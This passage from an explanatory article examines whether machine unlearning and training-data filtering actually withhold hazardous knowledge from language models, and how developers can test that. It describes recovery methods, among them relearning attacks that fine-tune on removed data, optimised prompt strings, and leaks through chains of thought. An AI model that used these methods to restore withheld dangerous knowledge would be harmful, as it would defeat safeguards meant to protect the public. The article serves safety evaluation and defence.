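The models' dependence on names also complicates the comparison between memory and reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers prevented four thinking models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters, from writing words from the algorithm's name. The success rate fell by an average of 23.2 percentage points, even though the weights were unchanged and still contained the algorithm. Some of what looks like reasoning towards a solution may therefore be a search for the name that helps the model recall the algorithm.

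With feedback, Qwen's thinking model succeeded more often but recovered no new algorithms. It succeeded in 20.5% of trials without feedback, 30.1% with its own feedback and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model, and recovered ten algorithms in each case.

The task also gave the models help that someone asking about a withheld fact might be unable to give. One prompt asked for a shortest-path method with a stated efficiency, which revealed that such a method existed. Test results then showed whether the model had succeeded. On the other hand, the unlearned models were small by current standards, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to larger models or other sciences.

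### What unlearned models reveal while reasoning

Most other tests look for unlearned knowledge in the chain of thought, which may contain it even when the final answer doesn't. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of the targeted material. It lowered the accuracy of final answers on WMDP, the benchmark that includes the biology questions O'Brien and colleagues used. But OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a judge, classified 19.7% of the chains of thought from an 8-billion-parameter model as containing relevant knowledge.

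That figure includes any chain of thought that the judge found to introduce relevant knowledge, correctly rule out a wrong option or support the right answer. A model that had never learned the answer might do the first two from general biology, so the figure isn't a recovery rate. A person reading the chain of thought could still learn something that the final answer didn't reveal.

Unlearning can also prevent derivation by making a model worse at reasoning in general. In the same study, negative preference optimization reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy to zero on three tests of mathematics and science. A developer who tested only whether the model still produced the fact could mistake that damage for successful unlearning.

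Skipping the chain of thought doesn't reliably solve the problem. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) found in *R-TOFU* that making a model skip or shorten its reasoning could reveal content it seemed to have unlearned. An answer given without written steps more likely comes from memory than from deduction, so this result is mainly evidence of incomplete unlearning. A developer who tests only one reasoning setting can also miss content the model still holds.

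*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* reports that unlearned facts were often easy to recover, and that multi-step questions sometimes worked better than direct ones. Its tests were mostly in English, and it leaves open whether a model would reveal more if it reasoned in another language.

*REDaCT* (2026) sets the stricter goal that a reasoning model should neither reveal forgotten information nor reconstruct it indirectly in its chain of thought. Its formal definition doesn't quite match that goal. It requires that the forgotten data no longer influence the model's reasoning and answers, and that performance on the retained data stay the same. If the retained data imply the forgotten fact, a model could meet this definition and still derive the fact. Preventing that might lower performance on the retained data, which would violate the definition.

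### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Algorithms are derivable, meaning they follow from principles without new measurement. Observational facts depend on how the world happens to be, so someone has to measure them. The pendulum formula is derivable from the laws of mechanics, but the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface is observational.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that someone could derive the formulas of some toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, so removing the formulas alone might not withhold them. The paper's example of a fact a model can't derive is whether a new drug it proposes is safe for people, which is why drug developers run laboratory experiments and trials.

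The fish-oil case contains both kinds of fact. Swanson could infer that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's disease, but only a trial could show how much it helped and which patients benefited.

A model may be unable to derive a fact even when the fact is derivable in principle. No one has been able to work out the outcome of perfect play in chess, and Zhao and colleagues' unlearned models could not derive Strassen's algorithm. An observational fact can't be derived from principles alone, but other observations may imply it, as the distances implied Paris, or the model may find the measurement by search.

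A model's reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments a user needs, even when the model doesn't derive the result itself. Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely candidates is correct, and each experiment can show whether the correct one is in a chosen half of those remaining. Finding it takes ten experiments, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the model uses general principles to rule out all but eight candidates, three experiments are enough.

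In some fields, a model can make the observations itself. Zhao and colleagues' models could run code and see whether it worked. A model can't test a chemical reaction unless it has laboratory equipment or someone to carry out its instructions.

### Does search make filtering redundant?

If a model can look up or derive a withheld fact, its developer needs other safeguards, such as classifiers that check prompts and responses. Critics argue that filtering then adds little. An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse has publicly made this argument about information on chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only information directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and that broader filtering had mixed results. The employee also expects filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools.

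The account gives no measurements, so it is hard to compare with the more positive result from Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic. The two may be compatible, since the one-third reduction in the Chen experiment could still leave a model more capable than its developer considers safe.

The case for redundancy is much weaker for open models, whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training could only plausibly work when people use a model through an interface that its developer monitors. In announcing their study, the University of Oxford adds that people can also alter and redistribute open models. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers, and the developer never sees the prompts. But the downloaded copy still lacks whatever the model did not learn in training.

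Kyle O'Brien, who supports filtering, accepts in a series of forum posts (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*) that attackers can fine-tune an open model on the missing material or supply it in the prompt. O'Brien expects even aggressive filtering to fail eventually as models become more capable, and wants developers to find ways to stop open models from learning the material or reasoning about it in context.

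Both sides therefore expect search and reasoning to weaken filtering, but they disagree about how much filtering still adds. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests and a classifier misses 50. If the model could answer 60% of the requests by search or reasoning alone, filtering would stop the other 40%, or 20 of the 50. If search and reasoning improved enough to cover 95%, filtering would stop only two or three. For an open model with no classifier, filtering would stop 400 requests in the first case and 50 in the second. These invented figures assume that the requests the classifier misses are as easy to answer by search as the rest. Filtering is redundant only if the classifier misses nothing or the model can answer every request by search and reasoning.

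Classifiers and data filtering also fail for different reasons. A user may get past a classifier by disguising a request, but that doesn't give a filtered model the missing knowledge. Supplying the knowledge in the prompt may help the model, but it also gives the classifier more to detect. Filtering could make a hosted model easier to monitor, because a model that has to search and reason produces queries and written steps that the developer can check.

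Search also affects how much a user gains from the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* raises the objection that someone might find the same information with an ordinary search engine, but leaves the question open. If the model only passes on a page the user could have found, the user mainly saves time. The paper also describes a user who already has the instructions for making a dangerous substance but needs a model to explain the difficult parts. Filtering might prevent this help if the explanation requires background the model lacks. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested could answer questions about an abstract in the prompt, but that takes much less expertise than guiding someone through practical work.

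## How can one estimate what a model could still infer?

A developer who has withheld a fact may want to estimate what a model could still work out about it, called the residual inferable knowledge. Neither compute slowdown nor the effectiveness score for supporting paths measures this for a single fact. The developer can add up the evidence in the remaining data or test the model.

### How evidence adds up

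Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Tails is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times as likely with the 70% coin, so each tails multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 1.5. Each heads multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Each tails adds 0.585 bits in favour of 70%, and each heads adds 0.193 bits in favour of 80%.

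If the coin's bias is really 0.7, the average flip favours the truth by

0.3 × 0.585 − 0.7 × 0.193 ≈ 0.04 bits

Over 122 flips this comes to about 5 bits, or odds of roughly 30 to 1. The result for a 0.8 coin is only slightly lower.

Odds of 30 to 1 correspond to 97% confidence, but the total evidence varies by chance. Its standard deviation over 122 flips is about 4 bits, so the evidence favors the wrong coin roughly one time in ten. This is why *Connecting the Dots* gives 122 flips as the minimum for 90% confidence; the minimum for 95% is 200.

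A filter that judges documents one at a time has only a single flip to go on. One tails raises the probability of the 0.7 coin from 50% to 60%, and one heads raises that of the 0.8 coin to only 53%. A filter couldn't flag evidence that weak without flagging nearly everything that mentions the coin. It would also have to be very thorough, because each coin in the experiment had 1,500 documents. Catching 90% of them would still leave 150, which is more than the minimum.

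The sum assumes that every document records a separate flip, but ten newspapers that report the same flip provide no more evidence than one. The sum also assumes a reader who makes perfect use of each document, and the models fell far short of that. The 1,500 documents contained about 60 bits of evidence, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both leaned towards 0.8 whichever coin they had trained on. Treutlein and colleagues left the question of how few documents a model needs to future work.

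### Enough evidence, too much computation

In the parity experiment, each document could contain far more information than a coin flip. Eight hidden variables, each 0 or 1, have 256 possible combinations, and a statement about whether a sum is odd or even can rule out half of them, so eight well-chosen statements are enough to find every value. GPT-3.5 trained on 32,000 statements but gave the correct values an average probability of only 80%.

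A related problem shows how far the computation needed for an inference can exceed the evidence needed. In this problem, a panel has n switches and a light that depends on whether an odd number of k particular switches are on. An observer can see the switches and the light, and has to work out which k switches matter. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), the number of observations needed grows only as k log n. If some observations are wrong, however, researchers believe the computation needed grows as n^(ck) for some constant c, which is hardly better than trying every combination. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that this is thought to hold even when errors are very rare.

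If five of 1,000 switches affect a light, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five. Since log₂ of 8 trillion is about 43, around 43 accurate observations could contain enough information to identify the right set. But an observer who has found four of the five still can't predict the light better than by guessing, so has no sign of getting closer.

Adding up the evidence therefore sets a limit on what a model could infer, but only testing a given model can show whether it reaches that limit.

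### Retraining on some removed facts and testing others

A model that no longer outputs an unlearned fact may still store it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) checks for this by unlearning a set of facts, retraining the model on four-fifths of them, and testing it on the remaining fifth. The retraining leaves out the tested facts because including them would teach them to the model again.

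This works only if nobody could deduce the test facts from the others. Knowing when other historical events happened, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If retraining on those events makes the model answer 1948 again, the information must have been in the weights all along. Facts about Camila's family would be unsuitable because some of them imply others.

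Deeb and Roger define complete removal with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, the method has removed the answer when

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

In other words, someone who examined the weights would be no better at guessing the answer.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam subjects and WMDP topics. They retrained each model on 628 questions and tested it on 157. Their measure was

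recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On the dates, more aggressive unlearning with one method lowered accuracy on retained material to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the unlearned facts.

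A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because the questions have four options and a model can score 25% by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, the recovered model scores about 53%. That is 79% of the original margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still recovered.

Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birth years for invented people, then tried to make it unlearn them. A model that had never seen any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% after retraining, so the facts were close to independent. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing would give at least 25%, so these methods seem to have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove. If so, benchmarks with invented people could make unlearning look more reliable than it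 is.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer an explanation for the high recovery rates. When they changed a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, the change also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84% as much. The method had mostly damaged something general, such as the model's idea of a capital. Retraining on other facts repairs that general idea, which also restores the unlearned fact.

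Their own method removes the parts of each update that many texts share, and stops once the model's predictions of ordinary text are 0.1% worse. They report that it lowered accuracy after retraining by more than 30 times as much as the best earlier method did. Accuracy can fall by only about 40 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so the earlier method must have produced a lasting drop of little more than one point.

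In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues added their own change to this approach and ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the modified method with RMU, an older one that pushes the model's internal state in a random direction when the model processes unwanted text.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | RMU, retrained | Combined method | Combined method, retrained |
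|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

These are the researchers' own results for their own method, but the difference is large. They explain it by how much the model's internal state varies in different directions. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes a few directions in which the state varies a lot. By their approximation, retraining for T steps reverses a share

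1 − e^(−cσ²T)

of the change in a direction with variance σ², where c is a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change in one direction, it reverses only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The combined method makes more of its changes in low-variance directions.

So the model may still hold the information, and retraining may just be too slow to recover it. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining would fail, because the updates in low-variance directions cancel out. Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar weakness in their test, which a method could pass without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the model.

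A test can also overstate what a model remembers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about invented authors and found that it got better at other questions from the same set. The researchers had written the questions after the model's release, so it had no memory of the answers to recover and must have guessed from patterns the questions share. Anyone who uses this test should therefore also run it on a model that never learned the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the birth years.

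The test takes little compute compared with pretraining, although it requires trying several learning rates. It measures memory rather than inference, because it excludes facts that a model could deduce. It can still help to tell the two apart. If a model states a withheld fact but the test recovers none of the comparable facts that the developer removed in the same way, memory becomes a less likely explanation.

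### How quickly a model relearns a topic

Someone who studied French at school and forgot it will probably relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it. Researchers can look for a similar head start in a model by counting the training steps or tokens it needs to relearn a topic. Deeb and Roger point out that this count means little without a baseline. A model that recovers after 100 steps may have retained the knowledge or may just learn quickly.

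The obvious baseline is a model that never saw the topic. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one model on English and Korean and another (the oracle) on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster than the oracle. A model with random starting weights, also trained to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model had kept some of its Korean in its weights, which no test of its outputs would have shown.

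Shilov, Cloud and colleagues made a similar comparison for biology in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), using 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia. They measured how many tokens of biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

| How the researchers withheld biology | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
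| Removing biology articles before training | 85 million |
| Also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |

The unlearned model relearned biology about seven times as fast as the most strictly filtered one. The difference between the two filters is more relevant to inference. Leaving in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment reduced the text needed to relearn biology by only about 8%. Some of that reduction may come from traces in those articles, and some from biology that the classifier missed.

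Relearning speed depends on more than the knowledge a model has kept. A model that has learned other programming languages learns Rust quickly even if it has never seen it. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the relearning text had the same format as the unlearning text. Some unlearning methods also make a model harder to fine-tune but leave the knowledge in place.

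Slow recovery can be misleading too. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with generators trained without it. After brief retraining on 20 examples, the unlearned generators for handwritten digits produced less of the forgotten category than the model trained without it. With photographs of celebrities, every unlearned generator recovered more than the model trained without the category. A model can't know less about a category than one that never saw it, so the slow recovery with digits presumably reflects some other change to the model.

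The main drawback is that the baseline requires a second pretraining run. The measure is also too coarse for a single fact, since any model can learn one sentence in a few steps.

### Planting stand-in facts

Traces of a real fact are hard to count, but a developer could invent a harmless fact and choose how many traces of it to plant. Researchers did something similar with the cities in *Connecting the Dots* and the birth years in Deeb and Roger's work, but they taught those facts by fine-tuning. The proposal below would plant the traces in pretraining data instead.

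The developer invents 240 ferries. Half are on time for 70% of their crossings and the other half for 80%, so the coin calculation applies directly. The traces are diary entries, letters and harbour logs, each mentioning one crossing. The developer divides the ferries into six groups of 40 and plants 0, 30, 122, 500, 2,000 or 8,000 traces per ferry, depending on the group. At 100 tokens each, the traces total about 43 million tokens. That is less than 0.01% of the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for each model, so one training run could include every group.

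For half of the ferries in each group, the developer also plants reports that explicitly give each ferry's punctuality, then uses the normal data filter to remove them. If the model is more accurate about these ferries than about the rest, the filter has missed some of the reports.

After training, the developer asks the model whether each ferry is on time 70% or 80% of the time. As with the coins, comparing how strongly the model prefers 80% across ferries should reveal more than counting its answers. The developer then plots the share of ferries the model identifies correctly against the number of traces. A perfect reader would be right 50% of the time with no traces, 74% with 30, 90% with 122 and over 99% with 500. If the model needs 2,000 traces to reach 90%, that is about 16 times as many as a perfect reader needs.

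The plot would be at best a rough guide to real facts, which differ in how familiar they are, how strong their traces are and how many documents they help a model predict. A developer could plant several kinds of fact to cover these differences. This would add very little to the cost of a training run that was already planned, but the finished model will have learned some false information, such as ferries that don't exist.

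### Tracing an inference back to documents

If a model infers a withheld fact, the developer will want to know which documents made that possible. Influence functions, which Dai and colleagues used to study grammar, can estimate each document's effect.

A model with a single weight shows how the estimate works. Let the weight p be the model's estimate of how often a coin lands heads. After 70 heads in 100 flips, p is 0.7. The slope of the model's error on one heads document is −1/0.7, or about −1.43, and the curvature of its average error is 1/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.76. The estimated change from removing one heads document is

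(1/100) × (−1.43) / 4.76 ≈ −0.003

Recalculating without that document gives 69/99 ≈ 0.697, so the estimate is right.

In the same example, all 70 heads documents get the same tiny score, so a ranking can't identify any of them as the source of the model's belief. Adding the scores together predicts that removing all 70 would lower p by 0.21, to 0.49, but a model that had seen no heads would set p to 0. When many documents support the same conclusion, influence functions can greatly underestimate their combined effect.

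A full table of curvature would need an entry for every pair of a language model's billions of parameters, so Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation in 2023 to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence fell to nearly zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order to those in the test sentence. A ranking by influence could therefore miss a document that states a supporting fact in the reverse order. Dai and colleagues' experiments are more recent but used far smaller models.

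In an online discussion of inductive out-of-context reasoning, one participant suggested using influence functions against unwanted inferences. A developer would get the model to demonstrate the inference several times, find the training documents that contributed most, and remove or redact some of them. This method seems most promising when the inference depends on a few documents. It would be much harder to use for City 50337, whose identity was implied by 5,045 documents of roughly equal value. The method also works only for inferences the developer already knows about.

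Scoring every document takes about as much computation as another pass through the training data, so a developer would score only a shortlist. Documents that taught the model arithmetic or how to answer questions may also score highly. Measuring the model's preference for the right answer over a similar wrong one removes some of these documents.

### Retraining without the suspected documents

Influence scores are predictions, which a developer can check by retraining the model without the suspected documents. If the retrained model can no longer make the inference, those documents were probably necessary. The developer also needs a comparison model trained without a similar set of randomly chosen documents, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

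One run of each kind isn't enough, because generalisation can vary with the starting weights and between checkpoints. Several runs of each would show whether the difference is larger than this variation, but each run costs as much as pretraining a model. The developer could save money by using a smaller model or restarting from a late checkpoint, but a smaller model may not make the inference at all, and a late checkpoint has already learned from the documents that came before it.

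The result can stay unchanged even if the deleted documents were relevant, because the remaining ones may be enough for the inference. If a developer deletes 1,000 of the 1,500 documents about a coin, the remaining 500 are still four times the minimum for 90% confidence. The developer would learn more by deleting half, then 90%, then 99%, and seeing where the inference fails. Deleting too much can also remove a skill that the inference requires, so the developer should check that the model can still make similar inferences about other subjects.

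### A plan for one harmless fact

Suppose a developer wants to withhold the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. A filter removes every sentence that gives the date but leaves reports of the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1987, accounts that say construction started in 1933 and took about four years, and the statement that it opened six months after the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge.

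The developer first checks whether these traces are sufficient by giving them to a strong model and asking for the date. The developer renames the bridge for this test, since the model may remember the real answer. The developer also plants anniversary notices for some invented bridges, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 notices each, to learn how many the model needs to infer a date.

The next step is to train small models on three versions of the corpus, with five runs per version. The questions ask for the year without offering options, which makes guessing harder. The table gives invented figures for how often the models might answer 1937.

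| Training data | Immediate answer | With written reasoning | With written reasoning, after retraining on other bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Statements of the date removed | 12% | 38% | 41% |
| Statements and known traces removed | 4% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows how often a model guesses the year from what it has learned about the period. The traces therefore seem to account for most of the 38% in the row above, though the filter may also have missed some statements. Written reasoning makes a large difference, as expected if the model is adding or subtracting 50 years. A remembered date would usually appear in the immediate answer too. Retraining on the opening dates of unrelated bridges should help the model express a date it already knows, but here it helps very little.

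Relearning speed can give a further check if the developer adapts it to a single fact. The developer trains some copies of the model on the sentence that the bridge opened in 1937, and others on the same sentence with 1934 or 1940. If the copies learn 1937 in noticeably fewer steps, the weights already favoured it. The models in the last row of the table should show a much smaller difference.

The developer then uses an influence function to rank the documents that mention the bridge by how much each one pushes the model towards 1937 over nearby years. Anniversary reports at the top would suggest that the model inferred the year, while a caption reading "opened May 1937" would suggest a gap in the filter. Finally, the developer trains five more models without the top 500 documents and five without 500 other documents about the bridge. If the score with written reasoning falls from 38% to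 15% in the first group and stays at 37% in the second, the top documents were responsible for much of the inference.

This takes 25 small training runs for one date, so no developer could do it for every withheld fact. Testing a few carefully chosen facts could still show which kinds of trace the model uses.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

If all these tests had found nothing, the developer would know only that these attempts had failed on these models. The best result among the attempts someone has tried can't be higher than the best result among all possible attempts:

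highest success rate observed ≤ highest success rate possible

Each new attempt can raise the left side, as comparing preferences did for the coin models and a step-by-step hint did for Strassen's algorithm. A larger model might not have needed the hint.

A success counts towards the lower bound only if the test didn't supply the answer. Some tests use an automated search to find a 100-token string that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Storing the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain those answers itself. This is unlikely if the search used only a few questions and had no access to the answers to the rest. But Feng and colleagues also ran the search on a model that had memorised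 the whole test, and the resulting string raised the score of the original model, which had not memorised it, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

The remaining evidence can sometimes provide an upper bound on what a model could infer. If only 30 diary entries about a ferry survive and nothing else bears on its punctuality, no model, however capable, can average more than 74%. The evidence gives no useful limit for the Golden Gate Bridge, because one anniversary report is enough to work out the year. The small models' best score after filtering was 41%, and a more capable model trained on the same documents could score anywhere up to nearly 100%.

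## What should be withheld, and at what cost?

A developer who wants to withhold the year the Golden Gate Bridge opened could delete every statement of the date and also the reports of its fiftieth anniversary. Deleting the reports would make the year harder to infer, but the model would also lose their descriptions of the crowds who walked across the bridge that day. Developers face the same choice with dangerous knowledge, where the material that would help a model infer it is often ordinary science.

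### Why supporting facts are often dual-use

The facts that support a dangerous conclusion usually support many harmless ones too. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, point out that making vaccines and developing biological weapons require overlapping knowledge. Similarly, defending computer systems requires understanding how people attack them.

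In computer security, the supporting material may include most of programming. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it didn't specifically train the model for cyber tasks, and it attributes the model's skill at them to general gains in capability. Opus 5 was still better at finding software vulnerabilities than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The model's training data probably included plenty of text about security, so this doesn't show that it worked out security from programming alone. But if general programming skill accounts for much of the ability, deleting hacking guides would leave much of it in place, and no developer would also remove programming from the training data.

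Anthropic instead restricts what people can do with the model. Opus 5 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often.

### What a wider boundary costs

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed more text than their weak one, but models trained with either filter did little better than guessing on fill-in questions about the missing biology. The model trained with the weak filter scored 1.6 points higher on general knowledge. With only one model per filter, a difference that small could be noise, but the weak filter had no obvious disadvantage.

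Any damage to knowledge of neighbouring fields is harder to detect. To measure the knowledge that filtering should preserve, O'Brien and colleagues used two sets of MMLU questions, one about general biology and one about other subjects. They left virology and medical genomics out of both sets because those questions overlap with the dangerous topic, but these are also the fields where filtering is most likely to remove something useful. The full MMLU score includes both fields, but they are only two of its 57 subjects. If each subject counts equally, a 20-point drop in both would lower the average by only 0.7 points.

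In protein models, even a wide boundary around the withheld data did little harm outside it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, the models' average error on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats, a unit of surprise. For a 650-million-parameter model, the difference on viral proteins was around 0.4 nats.

However, most of the loss on viral proteins was for viruses that infect humans but are not on the researchers' list of pathogens of concern. Vaccine researchers might want a model that handles those proteins well. In the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the loss among the families with enough test sequences. A filter can therefore look precise on average while removing a lot of material that nobody particularly wanted to withhold.

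Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model which requests to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. Models whose training data had medical tokens removed refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Models whose training data had whole documents removed had more trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests. Removing tokens instead of documents may therefore preserve enough context for a model to recognise a topic it has learned little about.

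Removing supporting facts by unlearning also has drawbacks, including damage to a model's general reasoning. Neither approach has an obvious stopping point. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that any boundary leaves grey areas for people to exploit, and they avoided the problem by using an existing benchmark to define what the model shouldn't learn.

### What developers disclose about their filters

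In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements about filtering from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result.

In its *gpt 5* system card, OpenAI says it filters training data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. The *gpt oss* model card, which covers models that anyone can download, is more specific and names hazardous biosecurity knowledge as a particular target. For those models, OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from an earlier model, GPT-4o.

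*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what attackers could do with gpt-oss, also reports that the company roughly halved the text it sampled from several biology-related datasets. This is a compromise between keeping the supporting science and deleting it. It might make rare facts harder to learn, but it would do little to hide a value that many documents imply, such as the coin's bias in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment.

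Anthropic's recent descriptions of its data filtering are more general. In the July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but doesn't name any topics that the classifiers target. It describes the filtering for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September, in much the same way.

The European Union also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 has one sentence on removing illegal content, by "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking", and the entry for other information about data processing is "Not applicable". Much dangerous scientific knowledge is legal to publish, so a section on illegal content wouldn't necessarily cover it.

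The 2025 criticism still applies to these descriptions, because none of them reports the filter's error rate or a test of whether the model could infer what the filter had removed. Anthropic has published more about its filtering research, including the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but its descriptions of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't say whether it used that filter on either model.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. The makers of Evo 2 named the category of virus whose genomes they excluded. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also showed that excluding viral proteins substantially worsened its predictions about viruses but had little effect on other predictions.

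Some secrecy is defensible, because a list of removed documents could help someone looking for dangerous material. But O'Brien and colleagues published their code, the share of documents removed and their test results without releasing the documents themselves. A commercial developer could probably do something similar, and could also report how well its model answers questions about a few harmless facts that the same filter removed.

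### Open models and models served by a company

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't give some users more knowledge than others or take the model back. Anyone who has the removed data can also try to restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring their largest protein model's ability to predict viral sequences would take 12 to 20 hours on one high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. Developers of open models therefore have more reason to withhold a wider range of data, but the benefit depends partly on how hard the removed data are to find.

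A company that serves its model through its own computers has more options. It could train a separate model for each group of users, but five groups would require five training runs. Roland and colleagues propose a method called GRAM, which needs only one. They add a small module for each restricted topic alongside part of every layer in the network, so that

h_out = core(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where h_in and h_out are the numbers that enter and leave that part of the layer, and Eᵢ is the module for topic i. The switch mᵢ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. A trusted virologist could use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else used it with the module off.

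During training, virology text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only some of the time. The aim is for most of the specialised knowledge to end up in the module. The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off had about the same effect on the model's predictions as leaving its topic out of training.

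In a simpler experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict a withheld category of stories as well as the restricted models did. It would need 61% of full training to match GRAM and 65% to match data filtering. So a model that had never read a story in the category still predicted such stories fairly well, presumably because children's stories have so much in common. Switching off a module wouldn't remove this kind of knowledge either.

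The test of how easily the knowledge returns was also fairly mild. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the missing topic, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million. In the 800-million-parameter model, training on restricted text also updated the shared part of the network about half the time, so switching off a module may leave some of what the model learned from that text. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

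O'Brien and colleagues suggest putting the restricted material in a separate database instead. A company would train a model without that material, then let it search the database only for trusted users. Their filtered models could use biology left out of the training data when it appeared in the prompt, so this should work for questions that a document can answer. The company could also record each search and remove a document without retraining the model.

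A trusted researcher might get less help from a filtered model with a database than from one that had learned the whole field, because reading a paper doesn't give a model all the background that a specialist would bring to it. The database also doesn't stop an untrusted user from asking the model to infer a restricted fact from the science it has learned.

A company can avoid this loss by keeping the knowledge in the model and restricting its use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available for general use but blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. This approach depends on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the weights.

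Each of these options requires the company to decide whom to trust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which proposes levels of access based on a tool's risk, criteria for legitimate users, and ways to verify those users.

### Restricting sensitive data before training

If data removed from a training set are still public, attackers can use them to fine-tune an open model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling some biological data before AI developers can obtain them. It divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them.

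| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
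| BDL-4 | Changes that could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

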